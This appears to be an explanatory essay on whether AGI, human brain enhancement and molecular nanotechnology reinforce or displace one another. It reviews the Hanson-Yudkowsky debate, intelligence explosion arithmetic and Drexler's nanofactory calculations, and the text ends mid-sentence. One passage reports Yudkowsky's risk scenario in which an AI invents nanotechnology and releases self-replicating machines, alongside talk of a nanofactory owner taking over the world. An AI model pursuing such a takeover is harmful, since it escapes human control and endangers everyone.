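# AGI, human brain enhancement and molecular nanotechnology: synergistic or independent routes to transformative change

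## The three routes and the ways they can be related

Since the 1980s, writers on the long-term future have proposed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), human brain enhancement and molecular nanotechnology could remake the human condition. AGI is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that humans can. Human brain enhancement raises the abilities of biological brains above the normal human range, through genes, drugs, implants or other means. Molecular nanotechnology makes products, including large ones, with molecular machines that control where chemical bonds form. People who write about one of the three usually write about the others too, but they disagree about whether any one could transform the world without the other two, and whether the arrival date of one depends on another.

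Transformative change here means change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. *Engines of creation 2.0*, by the engineer K. Eric Drexler (2006), compares the likely impact of molecular nanotechnology with that of antibiotics, the Industrial Revolution and nuclear weapons. Of these, only the Industrial Revolution plainly meets the definition. Antibiotics, for example, removed a common cause of early death but left most people earning their living much as before. *The Coming Technological Singularity*, by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), describes a far larger change, likening the creation of greater-than-human intelligence to the rise of human life on Earth.

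In *Nanotechnology*, a primer for policymakers, the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall counts agriculture, the printing press and computers among the revolutions that changed the human condition. On Hall's account, the printing press took a few centuries to do this and worked by enabling science and modern machinery, so one could equally credit science and machinery with the change. AGI raises the same problem of assigning credit, since much of what people expect from it would come through things it invents.

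### What each technology would do

If a drug company trained an AI system to do the work of a good medicinal chemist, it could have ten thousand copies running the same day, provided it could rent enough computers. A new human chemist needs some twenty-five years to grow up and qualify. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, pointed out that each copy could start with everything its predecessors had learned, and that an artificial neuron can run a million times faster than a biological one. For these reasons he thought that people might one day build a superintelligence, an intellect that greatly outperforms the best humans in nearly every field. AGI does not have to be superintelligent, though Bostrom expected the step from AGI to superintelligence to be much quicker than the step to AGI.

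Molecular nanotechnology is usually pictured as a factory. *Looking Forward*, from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that Drexler co-founded to promote the idea, uses an automated plant with conveyor belts, computers, rollers, stampers and swinging robot arms as an analogy for machines whose gears, shafts and bearings are molecules. The central machine is the assembler, which would join atoms or molecules by pushing them together in a chosen place, whereas ordinary chemistry lets molecules meet at random in a solution. The assembler would supply any energy the reaction needs through physical force, a process that *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* calls mechanosynthesis. Drexler expected assemblers to make almost anything from common raw materials, though not everything that could exist. They could also make more assemblers, which would make the products cheap and the growth fast.

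Most of what is called nanotechnology consists of materials with very fine structure, such as stain-resistant fabrics, catalysts and coatings, rather than molecular nanotechnology. In the Soft Machines blog post *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, the physicist Richard Jones calls this "incremental" nanotechnology and distinguishes it from a "radical" kind made of working nanoscale machines. Jones adds that living cells are already a radical nanotechnology, built on principles quite unlike Drexler's scaled-down mechanical engineering. Molecular nanotechnology may therefore have more than one possible design, and doubts about Drexler's version do not automatically apply to the others.

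Brain enhancement covers several approaches. In one version, parents have children who on average reason as well as today's best scientists. Those children grow up, find better methods of enhancement, and apply them to the next generation or to themselves. *Biointelligence Explosion* describes a bolder form of this loop, in which people edit their own genes, grow new neurons in a controlled way, and reshape the skull to make room for a larger brain. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) listed genetic, pharmacological, surgical and educational methods, along with computing devices implanted in the brain.

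These methods would arrive at different times and work at different speeds. A change to an embryo has no effect on research for two decades or more, until the child is old enough to do research. A drug acts on adults within hours, but only on the brain they already have. A brain-computer interface, a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or both, needs surgeons or very good sensors as well as electronics. A finding about one method is therefore weak evidence about the others.

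What counts as brain enhancement is partly a matter of convention. Bostrom's list of ways to improve human thinking includes everything from infant nutrition and less pollution to notepads and spreadsheets. Better nutrition mostly brings people up towards the top of the normal range, and a spreadsheet doesn't change the brain, so neither counts as enhancement here. Chalmers counted brains with implants as artificial, which would make part of this route AI. Here they count as enhancement as long as a biological brain does much of the thinking.

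Whole brain emulation, running a detailed copy of a particular brain as software, lies between enhancement and AGI. Bostrom describes scanning a brain slice by slice, mapping its neurons and their connections in three dimensions, and running the map on a computer using models of how the parts behave. Emulation starts with a human mind, as enhancement does, but produces a program that its owners can copy and speed up, as they could an AGI. Bostrom placed emulation at one end of a range of approaches to AI, with wholly unnatural designs at the other. Neuromorphic AI, which borrows the brain's working principles without copying any particular brain, falls in the middle.

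### Where the question came from

The question of how these routes relate is as old as the idea of molecular nanotechnology. In *Engines of creation*, Drexler (1986) expected AI and molecular engineering to develop side by side and combine in tiny mechanisms controlled by microscopic computers. The Foresight Institute, founded the same year, describes the book's theme as "a web of emerging revolutionary technologies" in *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology*.

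Vinge saw four ways science might produce minds greater than human: a computer that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent, a large computer network that wakes up together with its users, computer interfaces so close that their users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human intellect. He thought amplifying human intelligence was probably an easier route than pure AI, since in humans the hardest development problems are already solved, and he expected work on each to be useful for the other. Nanotechnology is not on his list. He considered the creation of superhuman minds the essential event, and thought progress without it would give only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

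Official interest came in 2002 with a US report on "converging technologies", edited by the science administrators Mihail Roco and Bainbridge. It covered four fields under the initials NBIC: nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. Roco and Bainbridge described the combination of the four as synergistic from the outset, so they assumed much of what is in dispute here. They also used "nanotechnology" in the broad sense, and hoped for improvements in human abilities, productivity and the quality of life.

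In *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) reduced the list to three overlapping revolutions in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. By robotics he meant AI beyond the human level, which he considered the most profound of the three. His scheme does not quite match the division used here, because much of what he wrote about genetics concerned disease and ageing, and he expected to extend human thinking largely with nanobots, robots the size of blood cells or smaller that would communicate with neurons. On that view, the strongest form of brain enhancement is an application of nanotechnology. Kurzweil also guessed that nanotechnology would arrive a few years before strong AI.

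In *Nanotech and AI*, a post for the Foresight Institute, Hall, then the institute's president, asked which of the two technologies would happen first and whether they would be "independent, symbiotic, or synergetic". The question is still posed in nearly the same form. The post is undated, but it mentions a first Foresight conference twenty years earlier and a Singularity Summit about to begin. The New Atlantis (2009) was reporting from that year's summit on October 3, so Hall most likely wrote the post in September 2009. He returned to the subject that winter in "Singularity: nanotech or AI", an article for *H+* magazine.

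Hall guessed that AGI would come first, with nanotechnology about a decade behind. He did not define his three adjectives, and "symbiotic" and "synergetic" are hard to tell apart. "Independent" is even less clear, since it can mean that a technology could change the world without help or that it could be developed without help.

### Four relations

It is better to drop the adjectives and ask about four relations, each of which can hold or fail for any pair.

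A technology is sufficient alone if it would bring transformative change, whenever it arrived, even if the other two never did. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to quickly develop molecular manufacturing, human enhancement and uploading, among other things. If most of the change that people expect would come from nanofactories, Bostrom's list supports the view that AGI would bring nanotechnology, but it is much weaker support for the view that AGI is sufficient alone. Testing the second view requires assuming that nanofactories are impossible and asking what ten thousand or ten billion copies of the artificial chemist would do with ordinary factories and laboratories.

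Acceleration means that one technology makes another arrive sooner. Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology and the wildcard of advanced software* (2007) gives the example of software that could accurately model how molecules interact, which would greatly speed up nanotechnology because experiments with real molecules are slow and expensive. Nanotechnology could also speed up AI. *Is AI Near a Takeoff Point?* treats nanotechnology as a driver of brain scanning, because finer instruments can observe a working brain more closely, and the findings may be useful to AI. Acceleration comes in degrees, so a claim that one technology will speed up another is of little use without an estimate of how many years sooner it would arrive.

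AI can speed up nanotechnology even if AGI never arrives. Drexler expected automated design systems to produce nanosystems too complex for unaided human designers, whether or not the design systems reached human-level intelligence. Hall thought events had confirmed the general point so fully that people no longer noticed it. In the 1990s he wrote a program that designed microprocessors from a description of the instructions they should carry out, and people were already starting to call such work design automation rather than AI.

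One technology is a prerequisite for another if the second cannot arrive without it. Writers often use words that suggest a prerequisite when they argue only that one technology would accelerate another. Kurzweil, for example, wrote that computers based on nanotechnology would meet the hardware requirements of strong AI, which sounds like a prerequisite, but a few lines later he concluded only that either technology could assist the other, and he expected progress in both at once. The difference matters for forecasting or steering these technologies. Blocking nanotechnology would block AGI if nanotechnology were a prerequisite, but would only delay AGI by some years if nanotechnology just accelerates it. Meeting a prerequisite also does not guarantee that the second technology will arrive, because it may need other things too.

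Displacement happens when the arrival of one technology makes another pointless. Chalmers suspected that enhancement of brains with a biological core would be "at best a first stage in an intelligence explosion", meaning a series of increasingly intelligent systems, each designing the next. Biological tissue processes signals slowly, and the brain's architecture may also impose limits, so systems without a biological core would eventually outperform enhanced brains. Enhancement could still be feasible and desirable. People might value a better memory even if machines did the science, but enhancement would no longer help drive the transformation.

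One technology can both accelerate and displace another. If Bostrom is right that superintelligence would quickly develop enhancement technologies, and Chalmers is right about biological limits, then AGI would bring strong brain enhancement early but leave it with little effect. Whether the two technologies look synergistic or like rivals would then depend on whether one considers only their timing or only their effects.

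Arrival dates can also move together when neither technology affects the other. The first three of Vinge's four routes depend in large part on better computer hardware, so a stall in chip-making would delay all of them. Chalmers mentions nuclear war, which could set back technological capacity in general, and a deliberate decision to prevent the research. A boom in science funding would speed up several fields, while a fixed budget makes them compete, so that one gains as another slows. If a shared cause fully explains how the dates are related, speeding up or stopping one technology does not change when another arrives.

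### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how far apart the answers can be. Say that AGI has a 70% chance of arriving by 2050. Say that nanotechnology has a 60% chance of arriving by then if AGI does, and a 5% chance if AGI does not. Nanotechnology's overall chance is

0.70 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.42 + 0.015 = 0.435,

or 43.5%. The same assumptions give four possible states of the world in 2050:

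| Invented example, state in 2050 | Nanotechnology | No nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | 42% | 28% |
| No AGI | 1.5% | 28.5% |

About 97% of the probability of nanotechnology comes from scenarios that also have AGI. If a forecaster lowered the probability of AGI from 70% to 30% and kept the two conditional probabilities the same, the probability of nanotechnology would fall to 21.5%.

The table does not show why AGI and nanotechnology tend to occur together. If the reason is that AGI invents nanotechnology, a ban that was certain to prevent AGI would reduce the probability of nanotechnology to 5%. If the whole association comes from shared causes, such as decades of peace and generous funding, the same ban would leave that probability at 43.5%. Nanotechnology might also arrive first in many of the cases where both occur, and help to produce AGI. All three explanations are consistent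 with the same four percentages, and only evidence about how the research would proceed can distinguish them.

The percentages also don't measure what nanotechnology would do once it existed. In the 1.5% of cases where it arrives without AGI, cheap self-copying factories might still change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nanotechnology would then be sufficient for transformative change on its own, even though its timing depends almost entirely on AGI. Brain enhancement, by contrast, could arrive independently through genetics and neurosurgery but raise abilities too little to transform anything.

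## Arguments about how each technology would affect the other two

Each of the three technologies could affect the other two, which makes six possible links. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) contains blog posts from late 2008 in which the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over several of these links. Most of the other arguments also date from before 2015, when AI was far weaker than it is now, and some hold up better than others.

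### From AGI to other technologies

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any human in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people could and set off what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make.

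Chalmers found that the argument rests mainly on a "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the one before, 49 generations would produce a hundredfold increase. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above where it began. Chalmers took diminishing returns seriously but found the thesis plausible. He pointed out that among humans, a fairly small difference in design ability can separate someone who designs a computer from someone who designs nothing important. Yudkowsky later called these gains "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and also treated them as the key issue.

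An intelligence explosion could happen without advancing nanotechnology. Chalmers distinguished abilities that contribute to their own growth, such as programming, from abilities that people want for other reasons, such as solving scientific problems. Scientific ability would grow explosively only if it rose along with programming ability, or if the machines became good enough at programming to build separate systems that were good at science.

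In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would do research better than any human, and possibly better than all humans together, and would therefore quickly develop any technology that people can now foresee. His main example was molecular manufacturing. He also listed very powerful computers, an end to ageing, fine control of mood, and uploading (whole brain emulation that preserves memory and personality). He presented all of these as applications of molecular manufacturing, so on his account AGI would lead to brain enhancement largely through nanotechnology. If that kind of nanotechnology proved impossible, the argument that AGI would lead to brain enhancement would need another mechanism, such as genetics.

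Bostrom's argument assumes that a shortage of good thinking holds these technologies back. There is some reason to believe this about nanotechnology. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Total Nano Domination*, thought that Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* made cautious assumptions about everything except debugging, where Drexler assumed that components fail visibly, immediately and without side effects. Programmers control every bit in a computer, yet it still takes millions of them to make the bits do what people want. If molecular machines are as hard to design and debug as software, AGI would supply much of what the field lacks.

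A reader of the same post asked how much research time goes to thinking and how much to waiting for computer runs and physical experiments. Thinking a thousand times faster would not make the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, collide particles any faster. If a fifth of a project's time is spent waiting, even infinitely fast thinkers would finish it only five times faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, suggests that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years, which would be possible only if most such waits are short or avoidable. Writers on AI risk rely on the same assumption. In one of Yudkowsky's scenarios, which the forum post *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* examines, an AI invents molecular nanotechnology and releases self-copying machines that live on sunlight and air.

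Human brains would be harder for an AGI to improve than software. A programmer can change an AI's code and test the new version the same afternoon, but an AI that had designed even a very good brain implant would still have to wait for surgeons to fit it and to find out whether it scarred patients' tissue. Yudkowsky thought that AIs might trade improvements with one another, but that only very advanced uploading and upgrading could transfer those improvements to human brains. On this view, AGI would accelerate enhancement, but mostly after becoming superintelligent.

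### Cheap computing

Programmers with more computing power can get by with less understanding. In answers to readers that The Conversation published in 2014, Bostrom gave the example of genetic algorithms, which try many candidate solutions, keep the best and vary them again. An extreme case is AIXI, a mathematically defined agent that would be superintelligent if anyone could run it, but it needs a physically impossible amount of computing. *Superintelligence 27*, an online reading group's guide to part of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, illustrates the trade-off with curves for the board game Go. Each curve joins combinations of hardware and software that play equally well, so a group with weak software can compensate with more hardware.

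One argument is that molecular nanotechnology would supply hardware for AGI. Yudkowsky imagined that a cubic metre of nanocomputers, drawing a megawatt, could run many uploaded people. He expected that someone with such machines would use them to build a dangerous AI by brute force.

This would work only if extra computing power greatly increased an AI's ability, and Yudkowsky's guesses about that were modest. He supposed that an AI of middling design might get only a tenfold gain from ten thousand times the computing power. At that rate, a hundredfold gain would take a hundred million times as much. One reader of *Total Nano Domination* doubted that any realistic amount would be enough, and another looked for an estimate of how much computing a cubic centimetre of nanocomputer could do and found none. Chalmers considered software the main bottleneck. Yudkowsky suspected that the hardware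 already existed, and that a well-designed mind of roughly human ability could run on a desktop computer from 2008.

AI has since advanced greatly on conventional silicon chips, largely because developers trained bigger systems with more computing power. This supports the idea that computing power can substitute for insight, but that power came from ordinary chip-makers. Today's AI did not require nanotechnology, and it would be surprising if AGI did. Nanotechnology might still make AGI arrive sooner, though the time it could save shrinks as AI approaches AGI by other means.

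There is a better argument for this link, which concerns how quickly people can make new chips. Chalmers describes a "speed explosion", an idea that the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1985. Suppose that human-level AI systems design new processors, and that they double processor speed for every two years of their own working time. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

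2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years.

After four years, speed would be infinite if the laws of physics allowed it. This calculation omits the time needed to manufacture each new processor, and today a chip company often has to build a new factory first. If construction takes even one year per doubling, speed would double only about once a year. A nanofactory that could turn a new design into working chips within hours would remove most of that delay. This argument concerns what happens after AGI exists, so conventional chips have not made it obsolete.

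How fast uploads run could depend heavily on whether nanocomputers or emulation came first. Yudkowsky supposed that if nanocomputers already existed when researchers made the first working uploads, the uploads might run at ten thousand times human speed and do a year's work in about fifty minutes. If emulation came first, they might run at a hundredth of human speed and take a century to do the same work.

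### Devices inside the brain

Inserting an electrode into the brain damages some of the surrounding tissue, and each electrode picks up only nearby neurons. Devices the size of a cell or smaller could sit beside far more neurons and do less harm. Kurzweil's nanobots are the best-known version of this idea, and Eth has argued that nanoscale probes are important. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom expected nanomedicine to stop ageing, which would preserve brains but not necessarily make them cleverer.

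It is less clear that device size is the main limit on enhancement. *SRG 4*, the same reading group's guide to another part of Bostrom's book, gives his reasons for doubting that brain-computer interfaces will produce superintelligence. Implants carry serious health risks, they have to compete with very good existing ways of getting information into and out of the brain, and the brain probably has bottlenecks elsewhere. Smaller devices would help with the health risks and might carry more signals, but they would do little for someone who can already read faster than they can understand.

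Bostrom also doubted that people could download knowledge from one brain to another, because each brain represents concepts in its own way. A billion tiny probes would produce a great many recordings, but neuroscientists would still have to work out what they meant. Nanotechnology could supply the data, so it might speed up enhancement a good deal without being enough to achieve it.

### More able researchers

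Bostrom said in The Conversation that enhancing people would make machines overtake them sooner, because smarter people would make faster progress in computer science. *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, a set of reader's notes on his book, quotes him extending this argument to science and technology in general, with AI and whole brain emulation as examples. The same argument implies that smarter chemists and engineers would develop nanotechnology faster.

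In a comment on his 2008 post, Yudkowsky suggested that when success depends on the very best people, removing 90% of a field's researchers slows it by much less than a factor of ten. The same reasoning favours enhancing researchers over adding more of them. Suppose that research ability follows a bell curve and that the best person in a field of 1,000 sets its pace. That person will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average (one standard deviation is 15 points on an IQ scale). Having ten times as many researchers would raise the figure to about 3.9. Increasing everyone's ability by one standard deviation would instead raise it to about 4.2, measured from the original average, which would otherwise require about fifty times as many researchers.

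Hanson would dispute the starting assumption. His test case was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to make a small team better at its work, including making better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to about a thousand computer professionals, years ahead of almost everyone else. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. The case is only an analogy for brain enhancement, since Engelbart's tools left the brain unchanged, but it shows that a brilliant group can foresee a technology without making it arrive much sooner.

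In the discussion under *SRG 4*, a commenter rewrote Good's argument with "person" in place of "machine" and asked whether it still held. One reply was that even a person far cleverer than the mathematician John von Neumann could not master every field, since studying takes time. Another was that a wasp could outdo all other wasps at everything and still be unable to build a simple computer. Greater ability helps a field only if the improved minds can take the next step.

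The most damaging objection is that genetically enhanced people may arrive too late to affect AGI. According to *SRG 4*, Bostrom thought that genetic methods might produce a population whose average member was smarter than anyone who has ever lived. One such method is iterated embryo selection, which fits many rounds of selection into a single human generation. But a child born in 2027 would not start doing research until around 2050. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that enhancement seemed to be running far behind AI, and AI's progress since then has made that judgement more convincing. The objection is weaker against drugs and implants for adults. It is also weaker for nanotechnology, which could still be unfinished in 2050 if AI does not speed up its development.

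| Link | Mechanism | What it assumes | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI to nanotechnology | Design and debugging by machine | Lack of thinking holds the field back | Experiments take time |
| AGI to enhancement | Faster neuroscience, genetics and nanomedicine | People can apply the results to living brains | Testing on people is slow |
| Nanotechnology to AGI | Cheaper computers and faster chip-making | Computing can replace insight | AI has advanced without it |
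| Nanotechnology to enhancement | Devices small enough to work in tissue | Device size is the main limit | The brain has other bottlenecks |
| Enhancement to AGI | Abler computer scientists | The work is not finished before they grow up | AI is far ahead |
| Enhancement to nanotechnology | Abler chemists and engineers | Ability matters more than equipment | AGI may do the work first |

### When links form a loop

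In simple synergy, progress in each technology would speed up progress in the others. For instance, AGI could design a nanofactory that makes cheaper computers, which could then run more copies of the AGI. Hanson described such loops in general terms, saying that one type of tool "aids" another if people use the first to improve the second. When the loops are short and the links strong, a whole set of tools can improve quickly together. He added that these bursts of improvement usually end soon, and that no more than three in human history substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

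Yudkowsky compared a loop to a pile of uranium, in which each splitting atom can cause others to split. If each improvement causes, on average, *k* further improvements of equal size, and *k* is below 1, a single improvement leads to 1/(1 − *k*) improvements in total, including itself. Even a weak extra link can therefore double the effect of a loop that is already strong. For example, raising *k* from 0.8 to 0.9 raises the total from five to ten. If *k* is above 1, the process keeps growing until something outside the loop stops it.

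The time each turn takes matters as much as *k*. A loop that relies on enhanced children growing up needs about twenty-five years per turn, while a loop in which AI rewrites its own software might need only days. The first loop could complete only four turns in a century, however large the gain from each.

### What a slow brain adds to a fast machine

The displacement argument is based on that difference in speed. Suppose a research job takes a person 100 hours, and a machine can do 99 of those hours' work a thousand times faster. The job now takes about 66 minutes, six for the machine and sixty for the person. If enhancement makes the person twice as fast, the total falls to 36 minutes. Once the machine can also do the last hour's work, the job takes six minutes and enhancement no longer saves any time.

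Better brains may therefore become more valuable for a while as machines take over more of the work, and then suddenly lose most of their value for research. Yudkowsky similarly argued that automating one step in a factory brings only a marginal gain while people still do the others, because the owner can't run the plant at full speed until all the people have gone.

*Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (Kitamura, 2025) treats enhancement as a way to respond to AI that surpasses people. It compares brain-computer interfaces, organoids (small pieces of brain tissue grown in the laboratory) and a combination of the two. Bostrom had already argued that enhanced people could not keep up with machines, because the physical limits on machines lie far beyond those on any biological cortex. He still favoured enhancing people first,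 so that a more competent generation would oversee the arrival of superintelligence.

One commenter on *SRG 4* argued that people and AI together would always beat AI alone, because AI has weaknesses that people do not. This holds as long as those weaknesses last. AI would displace people from a job only if it had no remaining weaknesses that mattered to the job, which is a stronger condition than being better than people on average. AGI as defined here could do nearly all intellectual work, so people could still be needed for some of it.

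AGI would not displace nanotechnology in the same way, because intelligence cannot replace manufacturing equipment. But it could make nanotechnology less important by finding cheaper ways to make things with biology or ordinary machinery.

### Competition for money and people

All the links in the table describe one field helping another, but the three fields also compete for investors and talented graduates. Hanson listed "cumulative advantage", where earlier wins help a competitor to win again, among the things that make competitions between firms more unequal. The idea also applies to whole technologies. An AI company can sell an imperfect product and spend the income on a better one, while a project to build an assembler may have little to sell for decades. A young chemist who wants to change the world may go to work on AI instead.

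A hypothetical example shows how the loss of researchers to AI could outweigh the help from AI tools. If nanotechnology needs 40,000 researcher-years of work and has 1,000 researchers, it will take 40 years. If AI draws away half of them, the remaining 500 will do 5,000 researcher-years of work in the first ten years. Suppose AI tools then begin to multiply their output. If the tools make each person four times as productive, the other 35,000 researcher-years of work will take 17.5 years, for a total of 27.5. If the tools make each person only 1.5 times as productive, the total will be nearly 57 years, a delay of almost 17. AI speeds up nanotechnology overall only if the multiplier is above about 2.3. The example probably exaggerates both the harm and the help, because it treats researcher-years as interchangeable, and they are not when one experiment has to wait for another.

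An early lead in one technology can also bring about another. Bostrom uses the term "technology coupling" for two technologies so closely linked that developing one predictably leads to the other. He thought that people trying to emulate a brain would probably learn enough to build neuromorphic AI before the emulation worked, so investment in emulation would have funded the development of AI.

### One project or many trading partners

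In Yudkowsky's most dramatic scenarios, a single group masters everything it needs, including manufacturing. Engelbart had to buy computer hardware and electricity from other companies, and he could not improve what he bought. A group with molecular nanotechnology might not need suppliers. Atoms of one kind are interchangeable, so the environment contains what Yudkowsky called "an unlimited supply of perfectly machined spare parts", and a molecular factory that could make solar cells could also power itself. The group could then use each improvement to make the next without outside help. Yudkowsky thought that someone who received a modern computer in 1950 could not use it to take over the world, because computers depend on a supply chain of chip factories, but someone who received a nanofactory with a library of designs might succeed.

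Hanson had already criticized this picture in a 1999 essay, "Dreams of Autarky". He thought futurists consistently overestimate how self-sufficient people, machines and colonies will be. A self-sufficient settlement would be much easier to build in Antarctica than in space, yet hardly anyone wants one there. Drexler's factory would need both control over atoms and complete automation, with quality control, waste management and error recovery in a single device. Hanson believed this would require AI far more advanced than any that existed at the time.

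He also doubted that cheap automated production would be local. Doubling every dimension of a processing vessel gives it eight times the volume but only four times the surface area. The cost of such equipment tends to be proportional to its surface area, so the cost per unit of output falls by half. Big plants therefore have an advantage that transport costs and the demand for variety only partly offset. Many manufacturers don't fully know how they achieve their quality, and they employ expensive skilled people because they haven't found out how to replace them.

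Yudkowsky conceded that a machine might make 25%, 90% or 99% of its own parts and still need one expensive chip from outside, so no country would suddenly become the only owner of self-replication. He also noted that even if some self-copying machines could spread across the Earth in two days, as one estimate held, their owner would still have to design weapons or some means of governing. He expected automation to increase gradually, as it had in DNA sequencing, with a few operators looking after ever larger systems until some needed none. He and Hanson still disagreed about trade. Hanson suggested that different groups might each automate one part of production and ship the results to one another. Yudkowsky replied that factories might work like ordinary computers, which do most of their work on their own general-purpose processors and rarely send hard problems to distant specialised ones.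 Hanson answered that computing and manufacturing were probably each well adapted to present conditions, and doubted that anyone knew which way those conditions would change.

Experience with AI since 2008 has supported Yudkowsky and Hanson on different points. Yudkowsky argued that a machine with humanlike skill at biological research would need a whole mind and could also learn many other jobs, just as an economy that can make toasters can also make dishwashers. Today's leading AI systems are indeed general. But several rival companies build them, using chips and electricity from outside suppliers, and ideas spread quickly between the companies, much as Hanson would have expected. This is only weak evidence about nanotechnology, because none of these companies has a self-replicating factory.

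If Hanson is right that a fully automated factory needs full AI to run it, AGI is a prerequisite for the self-contained nanofactory that would make its owner independent of suppliers. Molecular machines that people operate, repair and supply with parts would not need AGI, so a slower and less dramatic form of nanotechnology could still arrive before it.

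## Calculations of what each technology could do alone

Published calculations give speeds, growth rates and gains in ability that can be compared with the Industrial Revolution, as a rough test of whether each technology would be enough for transformative change on its own. Most of them assume that the technology works, so they are better evidence about the size of its effects than about whether anyone will build it.

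### A factory made of molecular machines

The most detailed design calculations for nanotechnology are in Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992). Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder that looked into the field as a possible source of catastrophic risk, lists the book's main figures, some of which are in the table.

| What Drexler calculated | Figure | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Precision in positioning a reactive molecule | About 0.1 nanometres | Neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond are 0.15 nanometres apart |
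| Speed of mechanosynthesis | Over 1 million operations per second per device | A fast industrial robot makes a few movements per second |
| Time to assemble a 1 kg object | Under 10,000 seconds | 10,000 seconds is 2 hours 47 minutes |
| Time for a production system to double its capital stock | Under 10,000 seconds | A car factory takes years to build |
| Strength of materials | Over 50 billion pascals | Strong steel wire breaks at about 3 billion |

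Small machines are fast because their parts move shorter distances. An arm one metre long whose tip moves at one metre per second takes about a second per stroke. An arm 100 nanometres long is ten million times shorter, so at the same tip speed it makes ten million strokes per second. Each small arm moves very little mass, but a factory can hold enough of them to move as much per stroke as the large arm does, ten million times as often. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler gives this reason for expecting high output, though his figure of a million operations per second is ten times lower than this simple estimate.

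The figures are also consistent with one another. If each operation adds one atom, a device working at a million operations per second places ten billion atoms in 10,000 seconds. The factory can copy itself in that time if it contains no more than ten billion atoms per device, including the device's share of the frame, wiring and computers. Ten billion carbon atoms make a diamond cube about 0.4 micrometres across, which leaves ample room around an arm a quarter of that length. This check rules out some arithmetic mistakes but is not evidence that the arm would do the chemistry.

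If the factory did work, Drexler could be badly wrong about its speed without changing the conclusion. Starting from one kilogram, thirty doublings would give about a million tonnes of nanofactories in three and a half days, provided that raw materials, power and cooling kept up. If copying took a thousand times longer than Drexler calculated, the doubling time would be about four months, and if it took ten thousand times longer, about three years. The present economy doubles roughly every fifteen years, according to *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias.

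Cheap manufacturing might still change less than these growth rates suggest. Manufacturing makes up about a tenth of the US economy, so if ordinary manufactured goods became free and nothing else changed, Americans would be only about a tenth better off. Without AGI, people would still have to teach classes and look after patients.

The case for transformation depends more on products that nobody can make now. Drexler expects machines that treat disease cell by cell, spacecraft with a tenth of today's mass or less, and enough carbon capture to return the atmosphere to normal in roughly a decade. In *Nanosystems* he calculated that a one-cubic-centimetre system could shed about 100,000 watts of heat, the power of fifty electric kettles, and that nanocomputers could carry out 10¹⁶ instructions per second per watt. Together these figures imply 10²¹ instructions per second from a cubic centimetre,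 the kind of estimate that one of Yudkowsky's readers had looked for and not found. The production figures leave out the time needed to design all these products.

### The dispute over feasibility

The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules, attacked the idea of the assembler in 2001. He and Drexler debated it in letters in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003. Smalley assumed that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms around a reaction. He argued that the fingers would not fit in the reaction space, which is only about a nanometre wide, and that atoms would stick to them instead of going where they should.

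Drexler replied that assemblers would have no fingers and would instead hold reactive molecules and bring them together, much as enzymes and ribosomes (the cell's protein-making machines) already do. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water, where they cannot make silicon, steel or most other materials that engineers want. Drexler responded that his factories would guide reactions mechanically, without depending on a liquid.

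Smalley's objection is strong against machines that pick up loose atoms one at a time, as assemblers did in many popular accounts. It is much weaker against a tool that holds one reactive molecule by a rigid handle, because only the tip must fit into the reaction site. Whether the tip would form the right bond and then let go depends on the molecules involved, and chemists can calculate the outcome one reaction at a time.

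The Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* describes a three-year analysis, finished in 2007, of 65 reaction sequences and nine tool tips for building diamond, graphene and more tool tips. The Collaboration, a loose network of researchers that grew out of work by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, used quantum chemistry to look for unwanted side reactions as well as the intended ones. This answers part of Smalley's objection for one family of materials. The analysis covers making parts, but a factory also has to carry, join and check billions of them.

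In 2006, the US National Research Council considered molecular manufacturing as part of a review of the national nanotechnology programme requested by Congress. According to Open Philanthropy, the Council's committee spent four pages on the subject and identified no specific error in Drexler's calculations. But it did not accept them as a reliable guide to future factories, because nobody could yet predict the range of reactions, the error rates, the speed or the energy efficiency. The committee also found the work hard to judge because it was neither ordinary science, which seeks new knowledge, nor ordinary engineering, which designs things that people can build soon. It did not find the idea impossible, and it recommended experiments to test the theory. Drexler regards the recommendations as favourable.

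Error rates matter a great deal because errors accumulate. The committee doubted that simple self-assembly, in which parts find their own places, could make complicated products, since the chance of a mistake somewhere rises with the number of parts. Mechanical positioning might make fewer mistakes, but it faces the same arithmetic. If a machine misplaces one atom in ten billion, the chance that an object of ten billion atoms comes out perfect is

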